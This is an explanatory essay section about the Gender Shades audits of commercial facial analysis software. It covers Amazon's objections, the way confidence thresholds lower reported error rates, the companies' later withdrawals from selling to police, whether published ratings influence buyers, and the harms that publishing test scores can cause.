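The first complaint was that the study had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex, and not facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, made a similar complaint about the press coverage. The critics were right that a 31% error rate in guessing sex doesn't establish how often police software will match the wrong person. But the study had encouraged the confusion by stating that it aimed to expose weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products".

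According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, 26 researchers, including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, replied that bias in one system is still a reason for concern about the other. Later that year, NIST's study of 189 recognition algorithms gave them some support, because false match rates often differed widely between demographic groups. A result for one task is therefore a good reason to test the other, but it can't replace that test.

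Amazon also said that the researchers had tested an outdated version, since it had improved the software in November 2018. This is a fair objection to claims about the product on sale in January, but the result still holds for the version customers were using in August.

The third objection was about confidence scores. Rekognition gives each answer a score, and Amazon complained that the researchers hadn't stated what threshold they used. Amazon recommends that police ignore any facial recognition match with a score below 99%. The researchers answered that a test should reflect real use, and that a sheriff's office in Oregon had admitted to not following the recommendation.

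A confidence threshold can greatly lower a reported error rate. When IBM ran its own version of the Gender Shades test on its new software, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but the follow-up found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which the software was at least 99% confident. Suppose software judges 100 women and gets 17 wrong, but it is highly confident about only 60 of them and gets two of those wrong. Its error rate is 17% for all the women and 3.3% if the company leaves out the other 40. A tester should publish the error rate with and without the threshold, along with the share of people who get no usable answer.

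Finally, Amazon said that it couldn't reproduce the study's results and that its own test had found no significant differences. That test used photos of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. This large sample would be good evidence about the newer version if Amazon had published the photos and the error rates. The researchers objected that ethnicity is a poor substitute for skin type. "African American", for example, covers a wide range of skin tones, so a good average could hide errors on the darkest faces. The researchers also said that the original photos were available under licence, and that IBM and Microsoft, which couldn't license them, had obtained comparable results by following the paper's instructions.

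Amazon and the researchers disagreed about who had refused to talk. Amazon said the researchers hadn't taken up its offers to collaborate, while O'Brien reports that Buolamwini had emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, the previous summer. Publishing the dates of all correspondence would help readers judge such disputes. In *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing* (2019), Buolamwini asked the company to submit the models its customers were using to NIST's benchmark. Amazon replied in its post that nobody could download Rekognition and test it outside Amazon's cloud, but it would welcome working with NIST on a suitable test.

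### Whether the companies fixed the problem

The follow-up used the same portraits as the first audit, so it can't fully show whether the software improved in general or only on those portraits. The researchers hadn't given the companies the photos before the retest, but the paper named the six parliaments and described the method, so anyone could have collected similar portraits from the parliaments' websites. A second set of photos from other countries would have settled the question. Without one, the safest conclusion is that the products became much better at guessing the sex of people in posed official portraits.

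Fixing one ethical fault can also create another. IBM responded to the criticism partly by building a dataset of a million face images to make its software work for more kinds of people. It took the images from Flickr, where the people who posted them had not agreed to their use in face recognition research. A test of error rates alone would show this as progress but would not measure the loss of privacy.

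In June 2020, during protests against racism in the United States, IBM withdrew from the face recognition market. Amazon stopped police from using its product for a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell its own to police until there was a federal law. Two years later, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features that guess a person's sex and age. The protests are the most obvious cause of the 2020 decisions, but critics, including civil rights groups, senators and shareholders, had already cited figures from the audits.

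The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* concludes that face recognition has become much more accurate but still makes more errors on some groups, and that the gaps may be larger in real use than in benchmarks. It reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. In several of these cases, police had searched with a poor image or ignored evidence that pointed away from the suspect, and better software wouldn't have corrected those mistakes.

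### Whether buyers use the results

Publicity can change how a company behaves even if no customer reads the report, because managers dislike bad press and don't want to look worse than a competitor. Ratings and labels are supposed to work by influencing buyers, and the evidence for that is less direct.

In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011), Janice Tsai, Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Alessandro Acquisti asked people to buy batteries and a sex toy from online shops with their own credit cards. Some participants saw icons in the search results that rated each shop's privacy policy. Others saw no ratings, or the same icons with a meaning unrelated to privacy. Those who saw the privacy ratings were more likely to choose the better-rated shops, and paid about 60 cents more on purchases of about $15.

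The experiment shows that some people will pay for an ethical property if they can compare it when they choose a product. But the shops sold the same goods, so buyers gave up only a little money, whereas AI assistants differ in what they can do, and a customer may accept weaker privacy to get better answers. The ratings would have to appear beside the price or the download button, since few people will look for them in a research paper.

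Labels can also seem to work when they don't. Los Angeles County began displaying hygiene grades in restaurant windows in 1998, and a study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader examined better data in 2019 and found no effect. There had been a large salmonella outbreak in southern California before the grades were introduced, and admissions then fell in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. The case for publicity based on Gender Shades has the same weakness, because something other than the published result may have been improving all the products.

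An experiment on an AI label could avoid this by assigning the label at random. Suppose 1,000 people choose between two assistants, and half see each product's privacy score. If 50% choose the more private one without the scores and 58% choose it with them, the gap is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 14. The researchers should also check whether people understand the label. If a badge raises trust by the same amount whether the product's score is high or low, it works as an advertisement and causes overtrust.

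Organisations that buy face recognition have often ignored the evidence. Buolamwini told Congress in 2019 that no rule required buyers in sensitive fields to consider error rates for combined groups such as dark-skinned women. She described a Brooklyn landlord who wanted to install a face recognition entry system in two buildings where over 90% of residents were people of colour. According to the 134 tenants who opposed the system, the landlord hadn't asked the supplier how well it worked for different groups. The supplier tried to reassure the tenants by saying that 40% of Fortune 100 companies had used its technology, but those companies' employees may look quite different from the tenants.

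The landlord's case also shows why better information may not be enough, since the landlord would choose the system but the tenants would be locked out if it failed. The Oregon sheriff's office had a different reason for not worrying about the scores. Its systems analyst told O'Brien that bias in the software didn't affect the results because a person made the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists considers such checks insufficient because the software is often more accurate than the person checking it and tends to fail on the hardest cases.

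Investors have used the results at least once, when Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to police. A proposal to stop sales to governments won less than 3% of the vote in May 2019. This suggests that a few investors take such evidence seriously, but not that a bad score makes it harder for a company to raise money.

### Harms that publication can cause

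A good score can reassure people whom the test never covered. Buolamwini (2019) gave the example of a system that identified skin cancer about as accurately as dermatologists. The evaluation images were overwhelmingly of lighter-skinned people, so a dark-skinned patient had little reason to rely on the result. Written testimony published by the House Oversight Committee Democrats describes a similar danger with weak standards, which can become a "checkbox certification" that lets companies call a product safe and fair however it is used. A tester can reduce this risk by listing, next to the score, the people and uses that the test left out.

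A ranking can be unfair even when its numbers are correct, because small differences may be due to chance. In the follow-up, Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women was 1.5% and Face++'s was 4.1%, or roughly four errors against 11 among about 270 women. If the errors were on different photos, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. Calling Microsoft the fairest of the five in a headline would therefore overstate the result, but the gap between either company and Amazon is far too large to be chance.

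Testing can also penalise openness, because companies that let outsiders use their products risk bad publicity that a rival selling only through private contracts may avoid. Gender Shades, for example, left out Google because the company didn't offer the public a tool for guessing sex at the time. A ranking should therefore list the important products that the tester couldn't examine, so that readers don't mistake a missing score for a good one.

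Companies will also use favourable results in advertisements. Microsoft could easily advertise its 1.5% error rate as "98.5% accurate for women of colour", without mentioning the date, the posed portraits or that the software was guessing sex. The FTC's order against IntelliVision shows that regulators can act on such claims, but only after customers have seen them. A tester can publish a sentence that companies may quote in full, such as "In August 2018 this software misidentified the sex of 1.5% of about 270 darker-skinned women in official portraits." Permission to quote it should end at the next test or when the company changes the model, whichever comes first.
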